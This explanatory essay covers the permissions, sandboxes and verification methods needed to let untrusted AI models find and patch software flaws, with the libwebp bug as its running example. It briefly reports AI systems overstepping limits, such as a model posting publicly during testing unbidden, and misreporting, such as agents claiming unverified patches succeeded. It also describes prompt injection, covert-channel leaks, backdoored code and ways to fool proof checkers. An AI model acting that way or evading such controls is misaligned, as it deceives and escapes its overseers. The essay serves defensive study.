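# Tools, permissions and compute needed to give untrusted AI models useful defensive tasks

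## The tasks, the models and what they must be given

Some software mistakes let an outsider crash a program, read private data or take over a machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a flaw. Finding and repairing flaws used to be slow work for a small number of experts, but AI models now do a growing share of it. They usually work as agents, which means that a language model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model then picks the next step. That software, called the harness, also enforces any limits the operators set.

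Defensive tasks often require wide access to computers, and the operators may have no good reason to trust the model with that access. One proposed solution is to treat the model as untrusted and check its output.

### Defensive tasks

A defensive task is work meant to reduce the harm from attacks or accidents. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the work on software flaws into discovery, patching (changing the code to repair a flaw) and exploitation (using a flaw to make a program misbehave). Defenders need exploitation too, because a failed attack is some evidence that a patch works. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was helping to detect threats but had not spread far into sorting and repairing flaws. AI has since moved into both kinds of work.

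A model can also try to prove software correct by writing a formal argument that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A separate proof-checking program then checks each step of the argument. Other defensive tasks take place on live networks, where an agent may only watch traffic and logs for signs of an intruder, or may respond to an intrusion under way. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose how to contain an attack or adjust firewall rules under time pressure. Defensive work also includes rolling out updates across a company's servers and, outside computing, designing vaccine candidates. For a vaccine candidate, the model proposes a molecule, and a laboratory has to make and test it to find out whether it protects.

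### Why a capable model can still be untrusted

An untrusted model is one that its operators cannot assume will pursue their aims, regardless of how skilled it is. A model that has done excellent work for months is still untrusted if its operators cannot rule out that it will act differently next week.

One reason for doubt is that training may leave a model with aims its developers did not intend. The Next Web (2026) reported that a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview posted on public channels during safety testing, although nobody had told it to.

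Outsiders can also turn a model against its user by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix a reported bug. The report contains a script, and when the agent runs it, the script sends a piece of the project's history to a stranger's server. Security work is very vulnerable to prompt injection because bug reports, suspicious files and records of an attack often contain text that an attacker wrote.

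Models can also do harm by mistake, and deleting a database by accident does about as much damage as deleting it on purpose. Models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, so Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, validated every finding before reporting it to the software's maintainers. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that model-written patches can also change how an application behaves.

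People still want this work done, mainly because there is so much of it. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, but they can act quickly. After an AI agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. Even a patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Google has described an AI framework that turned security patches into exploits without human involvement, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

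Human defenders are unlikely to match that pace unaided. Popa and Flynn (2025), who presented a patch-writing agent from Google DeepMind in *Introducing CodeMender*, expected people alone to find it increasingly hard to keep up with the flaws that AI uncovers. If defenders wait for a model that deserves trust, attackers could act in the meantime.

### One flaw in six stages

In September 2023 Google released an urgent update to its Chrome browser to fix a flaw in libwebp, a library of reusable code that many programs use to display WebP images. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, a technical analysis from the same month, explains the flaw. WebP's lossless mode stores pixels as codes of varying length, and the decoder builds lookup tables for those codes in a block of memory whose size the programmers had worked out in advance. A malformed image could make the decoder write past the end of that block.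 Attackers had already used the flaw. According to Popa and Flynn, it was part of an attack on iPhones that needed no click from the victim.

People found and repaired this flaw. An untrusted model given the same job would start from the unrepaired code and need some resource or permission at each stage. A permission is a right to read, change, run or contact something. The surrounding system enforces permissions, so they hold whatever the model tries to do.

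Reading the code is the task that requires the least, since the model needs only permission to read the source files. It returns a suspicion, meaning a place in the code and a reason to worry about it. Isosceles suspects that the original finders worked this way, by asking why nothing checked the tables against the size of their memory. A suspicion can be enough to act on. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026) records a similar flaw in a library for GIF images, which a model found by reading and which was reported without an image to trigger it. The patch carries the same date as the report to the maintainer. A model that can only read has almost no room for side effects, meaning changes in the world other than the result it hands over for checking. It can still mislead, either by raising a false alarm that takes up some hours of a maintainer's time or by failing to report a real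 flaw, which then stays in the code.

To test the suspicion, the model has to build the library, turning its source code into a program that runs. It would add AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report when the program accesses memory it should not. This work requires a shell, the interface for typing commands to an operating system. The model returns a working test version and the steps that produced it. While working, it could change any file its account can write to, including the compiler's settings and the tests later used to judge its work.

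In *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark of 920 real flaws, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) placed each agent in the same environment as the project's build, because engineers use coding agents that way, and then locked the test files and scripts against editing. The environment was also a sandbox, an isolated space that limits which files, networks and machines a program can reach. The claim that a patch is safe because it passed the tests depends on the sandbox, the compiler and the tests all working properly. Security engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work correctly for such a claim to hold.

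Most libraries need other libraries to build. The libwebp build in the Isosceles analysis depends on four other image libraries, for JPEG, PNG, TIFF and GIF files, which someone has to download. If the model downloads them, it needs internet access, and it returns a build environment with them installed. It could install a malicious package or read a web page that contains an injected instruction. It could also send out private source code or a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act with someone's permissions.

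By default, OpenAI's Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access, then closes the connection and removes any stored secrets before the agent starts work. A user who wants the agent online can restrict it to an allowlist of permitted destinations. Separating setup from the agent's work is most effective when people know in advance what the job will require, and often they don't. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) lists the ability to choose each step in light of the last as one of agents' main strengths, but an agent that works this way may discover halfway through that it needs another download.

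The next task is to find an image that makes the library crash. The standard method is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of slightly damaged inputs and watches for failures. GNOME's documentation on fuzzing the image library librsvg describes a script that fetches the code and compiles the test programs, which then run on virtual machines in Google's cloud. Google's fuzzing service had covered libwebp's lossless mode extensively but missed the flaw. An image that triggers it must contain four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that is invalid in one particular way. A single wrong bit makes the decoder reject the file harmlessly. The Isosceles analysis took about three full working days, even with the patch as a guide and a good deal of outside help.

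That difficulty increases the computing a model needs. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 300 runs in which a model searched open-source projects for flaws. Checking a suspicion took on average 11.1 times as long as forming it, though the ratio is probably somewhat high because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking. The model gave up on 63% of the checks it began. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

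The model returns a proof of vulnerability, which many researchers call a "proof of concept". This is an input that makes the program fail in a way that shows the flaw is real. The file is small and anyone can run it. During the search, the model could use up the budget on something useless or something its operators never asked for. A long search also gives it many chances to try other things within reach, including weak points in the sandbox.

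To write the patch, the model needs permission to edit a copy of the source code, and it needs the shell again to rebuild and test. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that coordinates several patch-writing agents, provides tools to search the code, build it, apply a patch, replay the crashing input and run the project's tests. The model returns a few changed lines, which could break another feature or introduce a new flaw, by accident or on purpose. They could also block the one known crashing input without fixing the underlying flaw, a mistake that CSET calls patching the exploit.

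A short patch can be hard to judge even when it is correct. After close study, Isosceles concluded that the libwebp patch works, almost by accident, by rejecting malformed images. The patch makes a first pass to calculate how much memory the tables need, so at first it appears to work by reserving more.

A patch protects nobody until it is installed on the machines that run the code. Installing it requires credentials and permission to change production systems, the live servers that real users depend on. The model returns a message that the servers now run the new version, but the real output of this stage is the change to the servers. A model with these rights could take a service offline, install the wrong version, alter settings unrelated to images or leave itself a way back in.

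Installing a patch faithfully can also do damage. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), on a study by the security firm Tuskira, reports that a repair can change a program's timing, a stricter check can reject input that used to work, and one upgrade can force a chain of others. Companies therefore commonly spend two to six weeks validating a patch to an ordinary software package. They also have to find every copy of the code, and a single flaw in ImageMagick, another image-processing library, can reach eighteen or more downstream packages.

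### Four grants

Beyond reading, the model mostly needed four kinds of access. Shell access lets it run commands on a machine with the permissions of the account it uses. Internet access lets it exchange data with machines its operators do not control. A compute budget is the processor time and money it may use; in *CyberGym-E2E* the standard limit was $10 and 90 minutes per task. Write access to production systems lets it change what real users depend on.

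Operators can give any of these without the others. For the OpenBSD search, Carlini and Cheng's team gave the model a shell and a large compute budget in a container (a lightweight sandbox) that held the software under test and had no internet connection. A model that proves programs correct may need a shell and a lot of computing power but no access to a live system. An agent that responds to intrusions might have no shell and only one permission, to block an address at the company's firewall, but that firewall is a production system and a wrong block cuts off real people.

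The grants also have greater effects in combination. A model with a shell in a sealed sandbox can ruin the files there, and if it also gets an internet connection, it can send them to someone else. The rule of least privilege therefore gives a program only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. That rule is hard to apply to the libwebp job, because the job's needs grow from one stage to the next and nobody can list them all at the start.

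Verified-output delegation means giving work to an untrusted model and accepting only results that pass a check. The checker may be a test, a program or a person. This approach is appealing because results are often tiny compared with the work needed to produce them. In *CyberGym-E2E* the median project has 613,227 lines of code, while the median reference crash file is 523 bytes long and the median reference patch changes seven lines. Whoever runs the crash file can see whether the program fails without knowing how the model found the file or what its goal was. The check must be independent of the model, since Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that their patches were successful without having verified them.

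But a checker examines only the result, and a model given a shell, an internet connection, a large budget or a live system to change can affect other things too. If a model has any of these, can checking its result still replace trusting it?

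## How to limit what an untrusted program can do

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a harm that checking a program's output would miss. In its example, a customer gives private data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to somebody else. The customer has the wrong output as evidence if the service does its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it secretly passes the data to its owner.

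Checking can deal with bad output, but preventing leaks and other side effects requires limiting what the program can do. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of such limits in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people often shared one machine.

### Rules for granting permissions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes security as a negative requirement, because a secure system has to prevent every unauthorized use. Nobody can be sure of having thought of them all, and in 1975 no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. The paper therefore offers eight design principles that make flaws rarer and less serious.

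The best-known design principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs to do its job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. A program with no access to the payroll files can't damage them directly, whether through a bug or malice. If someone tampers with the payroll, investigators also have fewer programs to examine.

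Least privilege limits a program only if the system enforces it, so another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. The system must reliably identify the source of each request. It also has to be careful about reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default and list the exceptions, as an allowlist does. Users usually report a mistake in an allowlist because it blocks something they need, but nobody may notice when a list of forbidden actions omits something it should block.

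Their other principles include keeping the protective code small enough to inspect line by line, requiring two separate keys for sensitive actions, and making protection easy to use. Ease of use has proved very important for AI agents. Anthropic's coding tool at first asked users to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more of them.

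Permissions can also change while a system runs. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the list of people who may read a file isn't enough alone to tell whether a user called O'Hara could ever read it. O'Hara may have the right to edit that list, or to decide who edits it, and so on.

### Hidden ways to leak data

Lampson's confinement problem is to let a program use private data while ensuring that it can't pass the data to anyone except its caller. The program could leak the data by writing it to a file that the program's owner collects later. If the owner receives a copy of the caller's bill, the program could encode data in the amount. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while a second program on the same machine reads the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody designed for communication, a covert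 channel. It may be slow and noisy, but it can still carry data with a suitable code.

Preventing a confined program from calling any other program would stop the leaks. Lampson thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. His weaker rule allows a confined program to call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined. To close the remaining channels, the customer using the confined program has to control what goes into them, for example by fixing the bill in advance or forcing the program to run at a set pace. This can take a lot of resources, so a customer may prefer to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

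A model that looks for software flaws can leak secrets through the results it hands over. The median crash file in *CyberGym-E2E* is only 523 bytes, but that is enough space for sixteen 256-bit encryption keys, though fewer would fit in practice because some of the bytes have to cause the crash. The danger depends on who will see the result. A crash file can stay inside a company, but a patch to an open-source library becomes public, along with anything hidden in it. The easiest remedy is probably to keep secrets out of the model's reach.

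### Confused deputies and capabilities

A program can also do damage with permissions it should have. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

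Complete mediation did not help, because the system checked the compiler's access and the compiler passed. The compiler was acting partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and it could not indicate which one a request relied on. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with its user's authority.

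Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and give the holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by typing the file's name.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two Unix commands for copying a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names, so it needs the right to open any file its user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` needs no other file access, although on ordinary systems it still gets all of its user's rights.

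Critics objected that nobody could take a capability back or stop it from spreading. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers both objections. An owner who may want to withdraw access later can hand out a capability for a go-between that forwards requests, then switch the go-between off. A program can pass a capability only to something it is already connected to, so a group of programs with no outside connections can't pass one out. This holds for open communication, but Miller and Shapiro set covert channels aside in their analysis, so Lampson's slow leaks remain a separate problem.

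### A sandbox, layer by layer

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes the sandbox design that the British government's AI Security Institute uses to test models. The model and its harness stay outside the sandbox. The harness sends the model's commands into the sandbox, which confines any programs those commands start.

The harness can inspect a command before running it, but this is weak protection when the model has a shell. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can't monitor what happens once a command starts another program. Limits in the operating system apply to every program in the sandbox, however it was started.

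The lightest layer is a process sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and connections available to a running program and anything it launches. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent lets the agent change files only inside its working directory, so a mistaken command can't wipe the rest of the disk. This protection depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, having no flaw that the program can exploit, because sandboxed programs share the kernel with everything else on the machine.

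A container goes further by giving the program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. Operators can also make the system files read-only and cap the program's resources. The sample settings in Anthropic's deployment guide allow two gigabytes of memory and 100 processes, which keeps a runaway program from exhausting the machine. A container still shares the machine's kernel. Operators who don't want to rely on the shared kernel can add gVisor, which intercepts the program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. gVisor adds almost no delay to pure calculation, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower, according to the guide. Compiling a large project could therefore slow down much more than a long calculation.

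A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the real machine. But the operators have to trust the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the code that imitates hardware devices. Anthropic's corporate customers also found that isolating the agent kept their security monitoring software from seeing inside the virtual machine.

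These layers protect the host machine, but a program may also do harm through its network connection. A strict network filter replaces the program's direct connection with a single channel to a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist. This prevents the program from sending files directly to a server that isn't on the list, but it is enough only if the permitted destinations are safe whatever requests they receive. Anthropic's standard filter, for example, checks only the domain name.

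Operators can also keep credentials outside the sandbox. The program sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding it. The program can't leak a key it never holds, but it can still use the key through any request the proxy forwards. A proxy that attached a powerful key to every request would be a confused deputy, letting the program misuse the key's permissions. The protection depends on narrow proxy rules and on the quality of the proxy's code. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the weakest parts have often been those written by Anthropic's engineers.

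### One permission can reach a long way

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, the things it may do directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause directly or through other programs. Karp (2026) gave an example in an online discussion. If someone has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, that person also has the authority to make the update.

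Suppose an agent repairing an image library has no internet access and can contact nothing outside its sandbox except the company's build service, which compiles code. The build service puts finished packages in a store, and the production servers install new packages from the store every night. The build service also posts its results in a chat channel that some outside contractors can read. In the graph below, an arrow from A to B means that A can change what B contains, does or learns.

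```
agent → build service → package store → production servers
              ↓
        chat channel → outside contractors
```

The agent has one permission, so only one arrow leaves it. Its reach is everything it can get to by following arrows, which is five places. Through these paths it can alter the production servers and send data out of the company, which someone who read only the list of permissions might miss.

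A path doesn't prove that the agent can do harm. The build service might hold back each package until an engineer approves it, or post only "passed" or "failed" in the channel. As Miller and Shapiro explain, the graph alone can rule out an effect but can't confirm one. If there is no path, the agent can't cause the effect except through covert channels. If there is a path, someone has to examine how the services along it behave.

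The company could remove an arrow by giving the agent a separate build service with no link to the package store. The agent could then reach only the new build service, the chat channel and the contractors. Or the company could keep the arrow and rely on the build service to refuse harmful requests, which would make the build service part of the trusted base. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about allowlists, and now suggests treating each entry as a grant of every function available at that destination.

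Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority. The difference is large here because a program with only one permission has close to the least permission possible, but that permission may give it authority over every production server the company has.

A program can gain new permissions while it works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a call to an unchanged tool can create a new account or credential with its own permissions. It also gives the example of a policy that lets someone hold either the right to read sensitive data or the right to publish, but not both. A system that approves each permission separately would not catch someone holding both.

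### Why agents fit the theory badly

Least privilege is easiest to apply when somebody knows what a program will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent gets a request in ordinary language and decides on the steps as it goes, so a reviewer has no fixed program to read.

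In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and should not have access to anything else on the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The system could clear the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, which is secure but loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to work out the permissions while that memory contains text that strangers may have written.

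An agent has to follow some of the instructions it comes across while working, such as the documentation for a tool it has never used. Ignoring all of them would be simpler, but it would stop the agent from doing useful work.

It is also hard to decide who should set the permissions. People can't write a new policy for every request, and if a language model writes it, that model becomes part of the trusted base. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still exploit the 1% it allows. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models tried to work out which permissions a task required. The models left out some necessary permissions and granted some unnecessary ones, so making the models stricter or more generous across the board would not solve the problem.

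*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more hopeful. Companies give employees permissions by role because reissuing them for every task would take too much work, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions each task needs. The agent never receives credentials for anything else, so it can't misuse them, however capable it becomes.

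That argument is strong for credentials, although the agent may still reach the same systems through a service that has its own credentials. The calculation also works only if the task description contains enough information. A request to replay one crash file on one version of a library probably contains enough, but an open-ended request to find and fix whatever is wrong with the library does not.

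### Where to set an agent's permissions

The broadest way to limit an agent is to choose which tools it can see. A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or sending a message. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as authority the agent holds at all times, and proposes showing risky ones only when the task requires them and the agent has authorization. Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in which six of eleven agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of scenarios. Hiding tools is simple, but it can't block the harmful uses of a general tool, such as a shell, while allowing the useful ones.

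Operators can also check each call when the agent makes it. Surapani and colleagues favour this over granting a broad credential at the start, and present it as complete mediation applied to agents. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses capabilities for this, which are signed tokens that each cover a single tool, expire at a set time and limit the type of operation. Other rules set which tools may follow which, so an operator could forbid sending a message straight after reading a password file.

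The same tool call can be harmless or disastrous depending on its arguments, the values the agent fills in. For example, an agent with permission to edit files should perhaps be able to change the decoder's source code but not the tests. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model writes rules for the arguments before the work begins. It sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so injected text can't influence it. For a payment tool, the rules can require the recipient and amount to come from the request or from a named field in a named source. The agent can still freely choose values that carry no authority. Such checks are not yet standard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on an audit of three agent frameworks, which all controlled access to tools but did not check the argument values of individual calls by default.

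Limiting the data that tools return reduces both the secrets an agent can leak and the injected instructions it reads. One approach labels data and keeps the labels on anything derived from it, so that the system can refuse to publish material that came from a private file. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs and discarding it afterwards. Lampson similarly required that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

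Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should only shrink as they pass down such a chain. Even when they do, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) shows that permissions that look reasonable for each agent can be dangerous together. If one agent can read customer records and another can post on the web, the first can send the records to the second to publish. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) therefore proposes blocking agents from contacting each other by default. To send anything, an agent would need a trusted authority to issue it a capability specifying the recipient, the type of data and the purpose.

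## How to check a result without trusting whoever produced it

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error. Checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication, and it doesn't matter who suggested it. A file that crashes an image decoder is also hard to find and easy to check.

A claim that no image can crash the decoder is much harder to check. Running a single file can't confirm it, and tests cover only the images somebody tries. Defenders usually want this stronger claim, because an attacker needs just one image that crashes it.

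### Asking an untrusted program more questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan showed in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) that a checker can sometimes confirm an untrusted program's answer by querying the program itself. For a given input, the checker should accept the answer if the program is always correct, and reject it with high probability if the answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do much less work than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem again.

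For example, suppose a program claims that two networks of points and lines, A and B, have different shapes, meaning that no relabelling of A's points would turn it into B. The checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result has the same shape as A. If the claim is true, a correct program can always tell which network the checker picked. If A and B have the same shape, their shuffled copies look alike, so the program can only guess. If the checker repeats the test twenty times, the chance that every guess is right is less than one in a million.

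This method works no matter how capable or dishonest the program is, but only for problems with a suitable mathematical structure. Most questions about whether code is safe lack that structure, so the producer has to supply another kind of evidence.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee worked on a problem much like the one AI agents now pose. An application can run faster if it puts a small program inside the operating system's kernel, but a bad program there could damage the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they had the application attach a proof that its program was safe. Necula extended the method to other kinds of untrusted code in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He considered a digital signature weaker evidence, because even trusted people make errors and sometimes act maliciously.

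The receiver starts by publishing a safety policy. In an example from the 1996 paper, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes later, a piece of data. An outside program receives the address of one entry, *a*. It may read both parts, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel therefore promises:

```
readable(a)  and  readable(a + 8)  and  (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8))
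```

The producer then writes a program, which in this case adds one to the data if the tag allows it. A fixed procedure works backwards through the program's instructions and collects the conditions that make them safe. An instruction that reads memory adds the condition that its address is readable, and one that writes adds the condition that its address is writable. Where the program can take two paths, each path's conditions apply only when the program takes it. This program skips the write when the tag is zero, so it needs:

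```
readable(a + 8)  and  readable(a)  and  (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8))
```

The producer has to prove that these conditions follow from the kernel's guarantees for every address and every state of memory. The proof is almost immediate here, though the full version also has to account for how computers handle very large numbers. If the producer had left out the test of the tag, the program would need `writable(a + 8)` to hold in every case. The kernel doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof would exist.

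The producer sends the program and the proof together. The receiver uses the program it received to work out which conditions the proof must establish, so a dishonest producer can't substitute easier ones. A small checker then confirms that every step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof establishes those conditions. If the proof passes, the program can run without further monitoring. Tampering with the package either causes a rejection or produces a different program that also obeys the policy.

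Necula and Lee tried this with packet filters, which are small programs that choose which network messages an application receives. Their software took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, and the kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check one. The proof checker was about five pages of code. The producer therefore does nearly all the work, and the receiver has to trust only the policy and a small amount of software.

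The guarantee covers only what the policy mentions. For the packet filters, the policy required only that they use memory safely and finish running, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed. The policy also relied on a simplified model of the processor that left out its timing and its cache (a small, fast memory that holds recently used data).

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so people can use it to write a program and prove theorems about it. A model can use any method to find a proof, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. These proofs can be very long, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million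 lines of Lean.

Lean's official guidance treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean is processing it, so a hostile proof could take over the computer before the kernel has checked anything. For high-risk cases, the guidance recommends the tool comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, and comparator builds the model's proof inside a sandbox. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted person's version. Checking a proof this way therefore requires trusting the sandbox as well as the kernel.

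The kernel is also part of the trusted base, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of numbers, is false. The proof was wrong, but the kernel accepted it because it skipped a check on one part of an unusual definition. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the same bug could make comparator accept a wrong proof.

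A second, independent checker should catch such mistakes unless it also has a bug. According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a week-old version of the checker nanoda also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, though the latest version would have rejected it. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving the report.

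In September, Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. It used a text operation whose compiled code gave a different answer from its mathematical definition in Lean, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on trusting the compiled code, and anyone could see this in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions.

People were bound to be suspicious of a sudden answer to a famous problem, but a false proof that some file-reading code is safe would attract far less attention. Models are also becoming good at finding flaws in checkers. Lean (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find a different kernel bug that same July. Using several checkers still helps, because a false proof must then get past all of them. Lean now hosts a site where anyone can submit an independent kernel.

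### Does a correctness proof rule out sabotage?

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that a proof of correct behaviour also rules out attacks nobody thought to list. Its example is an online service that adds positive numbers and comes with a proof that its output is always positive. If a message could make the service run an attacker's code, the attacker could make it return zero. The proof rules out that output for every possible message, so no message can let an attacker run their own code.

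The same reasoning applies when the code's author is untrusted. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts every list correctly except those containing one particular 64-bit number. Tests would almost certainly miss this, because trying every 64-bit number at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. But the program doesn't always sort its input, so the model can't give the checker a valid proof that it does, even if the checker has no information about what backdoors look like.

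Checking a program against a specification only protects against behavior that the specification forbids. If the specification only requires positive numbers, a service that answers 7 to every request meets it. A specification can stop outsiders from taking over a program and still let the program's author make it useless. To rule out all wrong answers, the specification has to define the right output for every input. Computer scientists call meeting such a specification full functional correctness.

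Even full functional correctness may not cover how long a program takes to run. For example, a password checker might compare one letter at a time and stop at the first mismatch. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, so it meets its specification. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can time the guesses and work out the password letter by letter. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* acknowledges that people sometimes forget to specify timing.

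A specification may also fail to rule out data leaks. A sorting program could return the right list and also send a copy to a stranger. To prevent this, the specification has to cover everything the program sends, or the programming language has to block the program from using the network. A program can also leak data through permitted outputs. If a specification accepts either of two answers, the program can reveal one bit of a secret through its choice. Lampson's paper on confinement describes a similar leak, in which a service hides data in its bill.

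Sometimes the specification is wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification mistakes in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, treats whether a proof is valid and whether its formal statement matches the intended one as separate questions. A formal statement can also be empty. For example, a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true of every program, including a sabotaged one. An untrusted model that writes both the specification and the proof could exploit any of these gaps, which is a good reason to have someone else write the specification.

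### The flaw beneath lean-zip

A proof about a program also assumes that everything underneath the program works. An AI-written compression library called lean-zip provided a test of that assumption in 2026. Ten AI agents had built it and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

This guarantee is useful but limited on its own. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker's file would usually come from somewhere else. The project had other proofs about parts of the compression format, but none about the code that reads ZIP archives.

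kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't give up on code it believed to be flawless. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran sixteen fuzzers, which together made more than 105 million attempts. They found no memory errors in the verified code.

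They did find a flaw in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. It held the total as a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero once it passes its maximum. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its compressed data as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. Adding 24 to that number gave 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into that space. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

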